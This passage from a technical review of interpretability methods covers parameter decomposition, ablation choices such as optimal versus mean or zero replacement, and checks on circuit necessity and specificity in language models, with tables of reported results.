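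Braun and colleagues tested the method on small networks whose mechanisms they thought they knew. One network compressed 40 features into 10 dimensions, so its weight matrix had one column per feature, as in the two-neuron example. Another computed 100 functions with only 50 neurons. The method found a piece for each function, and each piece used the same neurons as the original network did for that function. The researchers then disabled half of the pieces at once. This did little harm if the piece for the active input stayed, and much more if it was removed. Some pieces also computed part of a second function, which happened more often when the researchers divided the 50 neurons between two layers.

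In June 2025, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, replaced the network-sized pieces with the small single-matrix pieces described above. They also replaced the gradient scores with learned importances, and tested these by removing random amounts of the unneeded pieces. The new method did better on the same networks and handled some harder ones:

| Toy network | Attribution-based | Stochastic |
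|---|---|---|
| 40 features in 10 dimensions | Directions right, sizes about 6% too small | Directions right, sizes within about 1% |
| The same, plus a matrix that passes its input on unchanged | Failed | Recovered |
| 100 functions, 50 neurons, one layer | Recovered, with some mixing | Recovered |
| 100 functions, 50 neurons, two layers | Recovered, with more mixing | Recovered |
| 102 functions, 51 neurons, three layers | Struggled | Recovered |

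The pieces now belong to single matrices, so for the last two networks someone had to work out which ones form a mechanism that spans layers. That was easy here because the researchers already knew the answer. The results for these two networks also varied with the random starting point.

The two methods give different results for one matrix in the 50-neuron network, the one that carries the neurons' output onward. Attribution-based decomposition split it into 100 pieces, roughly one per function. Stochastic decomposition found 50 pieces that act together as one block, whatever the input. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey think the earlier result was wrong because Braun and colleagues had kept the wrong number of pieces per input. They may well be right, but they were unsure of the true mechanism beforehand, so this matrix can't be used to check either method against a known answer. Stochastic decomposition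 also split the matrix into about one piece per function when they set the importance penalty too high, though with larger errors.

### A language model with 67 million parameters

The 2026 version added the adversary and the extra penalty for frequently needed pieces. It also gave the importance network activations from the whole model, instead of basing each piece's importance only on that piece's own input. Bushnaq and colleagues applied this version to a language model they had trained on The Pile. The model has 67 million parameters and four layers, each with six attention heads. They allowed for 38,912 pieces across its 24 weight matrices. After training, 9,972 pieces were in use, and an average of 205 of those were needed at each position in a text.

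Keeping only the needed pieces noticeably raised the model's prediction loss, from 2.71 to 2.94. The original model had reached 2.94 about 12% of the way through its training. The loss was 2.84 when the unneeded pieces were given random strengths.

The attention layers provide the best evidence that heads were the wrong units. A head sets its attention by matching a query from the current word against keys from earlier words. In the second layer, one head puts about 60% of its attention on the previous word, and several others also attend to it. Bushnaq and colleagues traced much of this behaviour to one query piece and one key piece that span the heads. Disabling most query pieces hardly changed the average attention, but disabling this one greatly reduced attention to recent words. Subtracting the pair's contribution had the same effect in every head that had attended to recent words. Disabling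 only the most obvious head would have left the mechanism running in the others. These heads seem to collect mostly different information from the previous word, so they are probably not spare copies, although the evidence is weak.

### A circuit for "her"

Given "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues kept the pieces fixed and learned new importances for this one prediction. They did this twice. The first time, the circuit had to keep working when the other pieces were set to random and adversarial strengths. The second time, it only had to work with the other pieces disabled.

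| Pieces in the circuit | "her" with the others disabled | With the others at random strengths | With the others at adversarial strengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |
| 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |

In the six-piece circuit, four pieces detect that "princess" is female and carry that information forward to "lost", where the model makes its prediction. The other two respond to "lost" and raise the probability of an object pronoun. Disabling the last piece of the female pathway in the full model changes the model's top prediction to "his". The six pieces also produce "her" after "The lady lost".

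The six pieces would easily meet the usual standard of faithfulness, but the adversarial result shows that they are far from a complete explanation. Bushnaq and colleagues think the six fail to suppress other pathways that favour different words. But the adversarial result shows only that some combination of the remaining pieces can overturn the answer, not that each of them contributes in a normal run. Both circuits also give "her" a higher probability than the original model's 0.586, because the pruning rewarded a high probability rather than a match with the original.

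A second example shows how testing a stripped-down circuit can produce a false null result. After "< u , v", the model predicts a closing angle bracket with a probability of 0.547. Disabling the pieces that write the second attention layer's output at "v" lowers this to 0.015. If everything outside the circuit for this prediction is also disabled, removing the same pieces leaves the probability at almost 1. If the pieces outside the circuit are instead set to adversarial strengths, the probability falls to about 0.02, close to the full model's result.

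Two MLP pieces contribute most directly to the bracket. Disabling one lowers the bracket's probability from 0.547 to 0.158, disabling the other lowers it to 0.243, and disabling both lowers it to 0.046. These drops are hard to compare because a probability can't fall below zero. In log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of the bracket's probability to the probability of everything else), disabling each piece alone causes a drop of 1.86 and 1.32, and disabling both causes a drop of 3.22. The joint drop is almost exactly the sum of the separate drops, so there is no sign that either piece backs up the other.

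Bushnaq and colleagues also directly edited what one emoticon-related piece writes, so that the model completed emoticons as surprised faces. Ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples made the same change with fewer side effects. The researchers had also picked a favourable case, because the model seemed to have a few pieces devoted entirely to emoticons.

### Cost and settings

Each attribution-based piece takes as much memory as the whole network, so in the worst case the total grows with the square of the network's size. The smaller pieces remove that problem, but the method still takes a lot of compute. Decomposing the language model took about 13 billion tokens, a quarter of the number used to train it, and each step required several runs of the model. Judging from the dimensions that Bushnaq and colleagues report, the layers of the importance network contain about 400 million weights, six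 times as many as the model has parameters. Bushnaq and colleagues expect larger models to need larger importance networks.

Decomposing a model only for the texts of interest could save compute, which they suggest but have not tried. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) instead ties the pieces to the network's activity and tests this on an MLP layer from Google's Gemma. It cautions that a piece can be easy to interpret even though the information it writes means something else.

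The first method worked only within a narrow range of settings, and the number of pieces to keep per input was especially troublesome. Learning the importances removed the need for that setting, but the strength of the importance penalty still matters. If it is too high, the decomposition collapses and predicts badly, and if it is too low, too many pieces count as needed. Bushnaq and colleagues list six settings that usually need adjusting for a new model. Researchers can adjust them on a toy network until the known mechanisms appear, but they can't do this with a language model because its mechanisms aren't known.

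### Whether the pieces are unique

When Bushnaq and colleagues raised the number of available pieces from half the usual amount to four times it, the number in use stayed about the same, and the pieces did not keep getting finer. Only 2.7% of the pieces in the smallest run had more than one close match in the largest. For transcoders, which imitate a layer using a large set of learned features, the figure was 57% after a similar increase in size.

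Training from a different random starting point, however, gave rather different pieces. Bushnaq and colleagues compared each piece in one run with the most similar piece in another, using a measure on which 1 means identical apart from scale. The average similarity was 0.28, well above the 0.01 for untrained pieces but far below 1. The directions that pieces read and write were more similar, at 0.52 and 0.48, while transcoders with their standard training reached 0.81. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally valid decompositions. If so, the circuit for "her" is one of several possible descriptions, and a claim that a function is located in a particular piece should hold across several runs.

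The approach also assumes that a network's mechanisms combine additively in its weights. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* acknowledges that recovering the mechanisms depends on this assumption, and reports that it held approximately in the toy networks.

### Removals that still do damage

The language model's pieces did not survive every joint removal of supposedly unneeded parts. The longer the adversary searched, the more damage it found:

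| Adversarial search steps | KL divergence from the original predictions |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.26 |
| 320 | 40.22 |

Guessing uniformly among the model's 50,277 tokens would give a divergence of at most 10.8, so the last two rows are much worse than uniform guessing. Bushnaq and colleagues would like more robustness but argue that complete robustness is the wrong goal. Unused pieces each add a little noise, which normally cancels out. An unrestricted adversary could remove only the pieces whose noise is negative, and the remaining positive noise would add up and change the answer. During evaluation, they therefore make the adversary use the same strengths for a whole batch of texts, so it has to find faults that recur across texts. They have no firm answer to how much robustness is enough. An importance of 0 therefore shows that a piece was removable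 in the combinations tried, but doesn't guarantee that it is removable in all of them.

### Redundant mechanisms

Testing joint removals during training only partly solves the problem of redundancy. Suppose two pieces feed an OR gate. If the importance network marked both as unneeded, some tests would remove both and destroy the output, so training pushes it to mark at least one as needed. But once one piece stays at full strength, the adversary can't change the output by altering the other, and the importance penalty discourages marking that one as needed too. The method therefore identifies one piece and misses the other, much as ACDC's search does.

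If both branches read the same signal through the same matrix, a single piece could cover both, and removing it would disable both. But the importance penalty doesn't push training towards this solution, because the penalty is the same for one combined piece as for two separate pieces of which only one is needed. Mechanisms that only partly overlap are easier to find. In the language model, one key piece responds to "it" and another mainly to "there" but also to "it", and both work with the same query piece to detect phrases such as "it is". Training found both key pieces because each is needed on some texts.

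Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey also note that a piece can count as needed for an output even if the intact network would still produce that output without it, because other parts would compensate through self-repair. Finding those parts would take a further test, such as conditional co-ablation starting from that piece.

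## Checks on the result: replacement values, specificity and group size

An experimenter who has removed the right group of components can still misread the result. Performance can collapse because the replacement values disrupt later layers, or because losing any group of that size would break the model. Performance can also stay the same even though the group matters, if the prompts or the metric cannot reveal the loss.

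### False alarms from the replacement value

During training, later layers receive only the values that earlier components produce on real inputs. An ablation may give them other values, which can worsen the output even if the ablated component has nothing to do with the capability. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two kinds of damage. Deletion removes information about the input that later layers need. Spoofing adds false information, so that the model processes the input as if it were a different one, or receives contradictory signals of a kind that never occurred in training.

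Their example is a classifier with two possible inputs and two labels, which depends on one component to tell the inputs apart. If an ablation only deletes that component's information, the model should give each label a probability of 50%, for a KL divergence of $\ln 2$ (about 0.69) from its normal prediction. If the experimenter instead inserts the component's output from the other input, the model becomes certain of the wrong label and the divergence is infinite.

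Their remedy, optimal ablation, replaces the component's output with the constant that does the least damage. Let $G(x)$ be the intact model's predictions on input $x$, and $G_a(x)$ its predictions when the component's output is fixed at $a$. The optimal constant is

$$a^* = \arg\min_a g(a), \qquad g(a) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[D(G(x)\,\|\,G_a(x))\big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}_x$ is the average over the prompts and $D$ is the KL divergence.

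No constant replacement can give less damage than $g(a^*)$, the minimum of $g$. Zero ablation gives $g(0)$, and mean ablation gives $g$ at the component's average output. Resampled ablation gives the average of $g$ over randomly drawn outputs, which can't be lower than the minimum. None of these replacements carries information about the particular input, so they all delete the same amount of information. Li and Janson therefore attribute any damage above $g(a^*)$ to spoofing. The bound doesn't cover counterfactual ablation, because its replacement comes from a matching prompt and so still depends on the input. The bound also applies only to the loss that $a^*$ minimises, so it may not hold if an experimenter chooses $a^*$ to minimise KL divergence but reports the logit difference.

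Li and Janson compared the methods on the name-completion task, disabling each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads and 12 MLP layers in turn. They found each optimal constant by gradient descent, starting from the mean. The third column shows the damage under the optimal constant as a share of the damage under each of the other methods, for the median component.

| Replacement | Average damage (KL divergence) | Optimal damage as a share of this | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
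|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resampled | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

For a typical component, about nine tenths of the damage under zero ablation and two thirds under mean ablation came from the replacement value. Optimal and counterfactual ablation give nearly the same result for the typical component, but their averages differ by a factor of eight, so their results must differ greatly for some other components.

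The choice of replacement value also affects how good a circuit looks. When Li and Janson kept only 1,000 of the connections between components, the best circuit under optimal ablation diverged from the full model's predictions 32% less than the best under counterfactual ablation, 62% less than under mean ablation and 88% less than under resampled ablation. Part of this gain may arise because every prompt in this task calls for a name, and the constant used in optimal ablation can raise the logits of names in general, even though it can't indicate which name is right.

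Optimal ablation therefore produces fewer false alarms but more false null results. Li and Janson acknowledge that the optimised constant may bring in a mechanism the model doesn't normally use, which would make the component look less important than it is. Also, if a component writes the same value on every test prompt, that value is the optimal constant, so the measured effect is exactly zero even if the network fails without the component. A drop that remains under the optimal constant is strong evidence that the network uses the component's information about the input. If there is no drop, that is weaker evidence that the component is unimportant than it would be under zero ablation.

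### Zero and mean ablation on whole circuits

For whole circuits, the choice between zero and mean ablation seems to matter much less. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, searched for circuits in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters on six tasks (addition, Boolean logic, name completion, a multiple-choice question about colours, and an easy and a hard set of science questions). They removed each task's circuit and measured accuracy on all six tasks, first with zero ablation and then with mean ablation. The accuracy drops under the two methods correlated at 0.90 to 0.97 for circuits made of heads and MLP blocks, depending on how strictly they defined a circuit, and at 0.80 to 0.98 for circuits made of individual neurons.

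This agreement doesn't contradict the large differences in GPT-2 small, because the experiments removed very different amounts of each model. A circuit in the 2026 experiments often includes most of a model's MLP blocks, and a model that has lost those will fail whatever value replaces their outputs. Accuracy also doesn't measure how far the predictions have moved once the answer is wrong. The agreement shows that the conclusions about these circuits don't depend on choosing zero over the mean. Li and Subramani did not test the optimal constant, so both replacements could still spoof later layers.

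### Necessary but not specific

Li and Subramani built each circuit from 1,000 examples of a task. They ranked the components separately for each example and included a component in the circuit if it was in the top 10% for at least half of the examples. They used two ranking methods. EAP-IG averages the gradient over several points between the normal and the corrupted prompt, and RelP uses a single gradient calculation that treats some of the model's nonlinear steps as fixed.

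They measured two properties on 200 other examples. Necessity compares removing the circuit with removing a random control group, which has the same number of components of each type and none from the circuit:

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{accuracy without control group} - \text{accuracy without circuit}}{\text{accuracy of intact model}}.$$

The specificity gap is the drop in accuracy on a task from removing its own circuit, minus the average drop on the same task from removing each of the other five tasks' circuits. Suppose a model scores 80% on addition, 20% without the addition circuit, 60% without the control group, and 25% on average without another task's circuit. The addition circuit's necessity is high, at $(60-20)/80 = 0.5$, but its specificity gap is only $60 - 55 = 5$ points.

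| Circuit made of | Ranking method | Necessity | Specificity gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 0.56 | 0.7 |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 0.11 | 5.4 |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 0.49 | 29.4 |
| Neurons | RelP | 0.50 | 26.8 |

Removing an EAP-IG circuit of heads and MLP blocks hurt performance on its own task barely more than removing an unrelated task's circuit did. For RelP, this difference averaged 5.4 points, almost entirely because of the two Gemma models, where it was about 13 points. It was between −1 and 1 point in the two Llama models and Qwen3.

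The neuron circuits were much more specific. In Gemma 2 2B, removing the neuron circuit for addition eliminated all accuracy on addition, and removing the circuits for the three multiple-choice tasks reduced accuracy on those tasks by 55 to 72%. Removing another task's circuit reduced accuracy on these four tasks by 26 to 31%, so even with neuron circuits, a quarter of the accuracy on a task could be lost for reasons unrelated to it. The neuron circuits were also smaller than the others, averaging 2,242 neurons in that model (less than 1% of the total), which may partly explain their specificity.

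The ranking method affected a circuit's membership more than the task did. Li and Subramani measured overlap as the number of components two circuits share, divided by the number in either. EAP-IG circuits for different tasks overlapped by 0.56 on average, whereas the EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task overlapped by 0.23. The overlap between tasks comes mainly from MLP blocks. In Llama-3.2-3B, 14 of the 17 components shared by the EAP-IG circuits of all six tasks were MLP blocks.

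The specificity gap of the EAP-IG circuits could hardly have been large. In the two Gemma models, MLP blocks make up 93.5% and 98.5% of the circuits, and each circuit contains most of the model's MLP blocks, so ablating it would probably disrupt any task. The necessity scores have a related problem, because the control group has to come from outside the circuit. Llama's addition circuit includes all 28 of the model's MLP blocks, which leaves none for the control. Some of the necessity score of 0.56 may therefore reflect the difference between ablating MLP blocks, which contain thousands of neurons each, and ablating attention heads.

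Li and Subramani also removed only the components that one task's circuit did not share with another's. On five of the six tasks, this reduced performance on other tasks about as much as on the intended one. The exception was addition, which lost 95% of its accuracy while the other tasks lost 25%. They suggest that shared components may be general machinery that many tasks need, like the adders in the MOS 6502 processor.

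### Groups that are too large

Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures*, removed even larger groups. Hybrid language models combine ordinary attention with a mechanism that needs less computation to process long texts. In Qwen3.5-0.8B, 18 layers use linear attention, which is one such mechanism, and 6 use ordinary attention. In Falcon-H1-0.5B, each of the 36 blocks runs attention alongside a state-space path, which carries a compressed summary of the text forward. The researchers removed every component of one kind at once and tested the models on GSM8K's school mathematics problems and on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, where guessing scores about 25%.

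| Removed | GSM8K before | GSM8K after | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen: linear attention | 35% | 0% | 48.9% | 25.0% |
| Qwen: ordinary attention | 35% | 0% | 48.9% | 21.4% |
| Falcon: state-space paths | 40% | 3% | 56.8% | 22.4% |
| Falcon: attention paths | 40% | 0% | 56.8% | 22.8% |

Three of the four removals reduced the GSM8K score to zero, and the fourth reduced it nearly to zero. Together, these results support only the claim that both kinds of component are needed for arithmetic. An experimenter who had tried only one removal might have concluded that arithmetic is located in the part removed. The exam results also show that the models could no longer do much else.

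Removing random groups of layers gave nearly the same accuracy as removing layers of one type, which confirms that the accuracy figures provide little information. Averaged over five benchmarks, Qwen scored 20.2% without its 18 linear layers and 19.9% without 18 random layers. It scored 21.0% without its 6 attention layers and 20.6% without 6 random layers.

Perplexity, which rises as a model gives the actual next words lower probabilities, has no floor of this kind and did separate the groups. The intact Qwen model had a perplexity of 7.6. It rose to 625 without the 6 ordinary attention layers and to 268,337 without the 18 linear attention layers, though the two removals also differed in size. Borobia and colleagues report that removing 6 random layers was far worse than removing the 6 attention layers, with an average perplexity of 41,154 over five trials. But one trial happened to include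 the first layer and reached 204,370. The other four averaged only 350, which is below the 625 for the attention layers, so removing the first layer in one of so few trials reversed the comparison.

Smaller groups were more informative. Borobia and colleagues also removed one kind of component from only a third of Falcon's blocks. In the middle third, the two removals did similar damage to the exam and to ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, but very different damage to arithmetic:

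| Removed from the middle third | GSM8K | MMLU | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% | 56.8% | 73.6% |
| State-space paths | 28% | 45.4% | 59.2% |
| Attention paths | 0% | 44.1% | 55.5% |

Each group contains 12 components from the same blocks, so neither group size nor depth explains the difference. The ablated models attempted only 50 problems, but a difference between 14 correct answers and none is unlikely to be due to chance. This is reasonable evidence that solving these problems depends particularly on attention in the middle blocks. Working through several steps may depend on that attention more than the arithmetic does.

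### Groups that change nothing

Removing a group can also have almost no effect. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, trained a sparse autoencoder on GPT-2 small's activity in layer 9 at the last word of name-completion prompts. For each of the 16 names in the prompts, at least one feature was strongly active when that name was the right answer and much less active when it was the repeated name. Disabling the 15 most selective features together lowered the average logit difference only from 3.71 to 3.33, and the model still gave the right name on 98.4% of prompts.

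Disabling all 15 features together is a poor test of Munigety's conclusion that the model has redundant pathways for the task, though earlier experiments on the backup heads make that conclusion plausible. Disabling one feature lowered the logit difference by about 0.67 on prompts where its name was the answer and hardly changed it on other prompts. The ten most selective features respond to ten different names, and each prompt has only one right name, so disabling all 15 removes perhaps one or two features that matter on any given prompt. The experiment is closer to 15 single ablations on different prompts than to a joint ablation, and the drop of 0.38 is within the range for single features, 0.30 to 1.16. A better test would disable every feature that responds to "Mary" and measure the effect on prompts where "Mary" is the answer.

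The features also limit the result because they describe the activity only at the last word, and heads in layers 10 and 11 can still copy the name from its earlier position in the prompt. Even at the last word, the 15 features accounted for only 30.7% of the variation, compared with 99.7% for all 1,024.

Li and Subramani found a similar null result in Gemma 2 2B. Disabling the 256 features shared by at least half of their name-completion examples left accuracy at 100%. When they disabled each example's own top 10% of features, the log-probability of the right name fell by 12 to 20, making the name at least 100,000 times less likely. They infer that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that pick out the name vary between examples. The second removal was much larger, at more than a thousand features per example, so its size probably explains some of the difference.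 Still, a group chosen because many prompts share its parts can leave out the parts that determine each answer.

### Information that can be read but isn't used

*When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) reports the most thorough null result. It taught four language models simple operations on strings of digits, such as moving every digit one place to the left. Each skill was a block of 20 learned input vectors placed before the digits, and the model stayed unchanged. The paper used a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity, to find the coordinates of the residual stream at the equals sign from which information about the skill was easiest to read. Replacing as many as 256 of these coordinates with their averages left the skill's accuracy unchanged in all 32 cases.

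A probe can recover a signal from activity that the network's next layer does not use. Suppose a signal $s$ appears in two coordinates, $h_1 = s$ and $h_2 = s$, and the next layer computes its output from $h_1$ alone. A probe trained on $h_2$ would recover $s$ perfectly, yet removing $h_2$ would not change the layer's output. Training a probe can pick out any coordinate that varies with $s$, but only the network's weights determine which coordinates affect the output. The second coordinate might be a by-product of an earlier calculation that no later layer uses.

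The null result alone doesn't show whether a coordinate is unused or merely redundant, like an input to the OR network. In the skills experiment, the same information might also have been available at the digits, which the ablation left intact. *When Skills Fail to Compose* reports other experiments showing that activity at the digits and the equals sign can influence the answer. When a model failed to apply two skills at once, copying in the entire state at one or both of these places from a run that had preserved the first skill often helped. In the three smaller models, this raised accuracy by at least 10 points in 19 of 30 cases. These results don't contradict the null result, because the copied states contain far more than the probe's coordinates.

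Features that are easy to recognise may not matter most either. Among Munigety's ten most selective features, the more selective ones tended to have smaller effects (correlation −0.56). The feature for "Sid" was 321 times as active when Sid was the answer as when Sid was the repeated name, but disabling it had an effect of only 0.34. The feature for "Jane" had a ratio of 19 and an effect of 1.16. A correlation of this size among ten features could be due to chance, so it is better evidence against ranking features by selectivity alone than for a general rule that more selective features have smaller effects.

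### Controls

These errors call for different controls:

| Possible error | Control |
|---|---|
| The replacement value causes the damage | Repeat the test with several replacement values, including an optimal constant if possible |
| Any group of that size would do the same damage | Remove random groups matched in number, type and layer |
| The group supports many tasks | Measure unrelated tasks, and remove the groups found for them |
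| The group fits only the prompts used to choose it | Measure the effect on new prompts, some with different wording |
| The test could not have detected an effect | Use a metric with room to move, and remove something known to matter |

Testing several replacement values takes little compute with zero and mean ablation but takes more with optimal constants. The best constant for one component depends on which others are ablated, so an experimenter has to optimise all the constants in a group together and repeat this for every new group.

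Random groups are useful only if they resemble the chosen group and there are enough of them. Counting components is a poor way to compare group sizes when one group contains MLP blocks and the other contains heads. Depth matters too, as the trial that included Qwen's first layer shows. Gong and colleagues also matched their wrong sets to the name movers by the amount of damage done.

The number of random groups limits how strong the evidence can be. If none of $n$ random groups does as much damage as the chosen one, the p-value is $1/(n+1)$, the smallest the comparison can give. With five random groups, that is 0.17. Testing several hypotheses raises the minimum to $m/(n+1)$ for $m$ tests under the correction that *When Skills Fail to Compose* uses. Its original plan was to compare nine skills with 100 random sets of heads each, which could not have given a corrected p-value below $9/101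 = 0.089$ however large the effect. Increasing this to 400 sets per skill lowered the minimum to 0.022.

In the smallest model, stopping four chosen heads from reading a skill's input vectors lowered the rate at which the model applied that skill by 50 to 98 points for three of the nine skills. For each of these three, 95% of the random sets of heads lowered the rate by less than 3 points.

Some tasks break more easily than others, which complicates comparisons between unrelated tasks. A mathematics problem with several steps fails if any one step goes wrong, so general damage will usually affect it before it affects a multiple-choice question. Greater damage to mathematics is therefore weak evidence of specificity. The specificity gap avoids this problem because it compares the effects of removing different circuits on the same task. The comparison task must also have room to get worse.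 In one of Li and Subramani's tests, Gemma 2 2B scored only 51% on true-or-false logic questions before ablation, which is close to chance, so no circuit could have appeared necessary.

Measuring the chosen components on new prompts guards against selection effects. Some components rank highly partly by luck, and reusing the prompts that selected them counts that luck as part of the effect. Separate prompts from the same template correct for this, but they don't show whether the result holds for other wording. When Munigety changed "gave a drink to" into a construction like "it was John who handed a drink to", the features were still strongly active on their names, but the average effect of disabling one fell from 0.89 to 0.42. The contribution of head 9.9, measured by restoring its normal output, hardly changed. With names that had not appeared in training, the most active feature was always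 one of three others, never one of the ten chosen.

A null result also needs evidence that the test could have detected an effect. In the skills experiments on attention, blocking all access to a skill's own input vectors lowered the rate at which the model applied that skill from 100% to 0% in every case, which shows that the blocking worked. Removing every component is a less reliable reference point, since disabling all 144 heads in GPT-2 small did less damage than disabling the 26 in the name-completion circuit.
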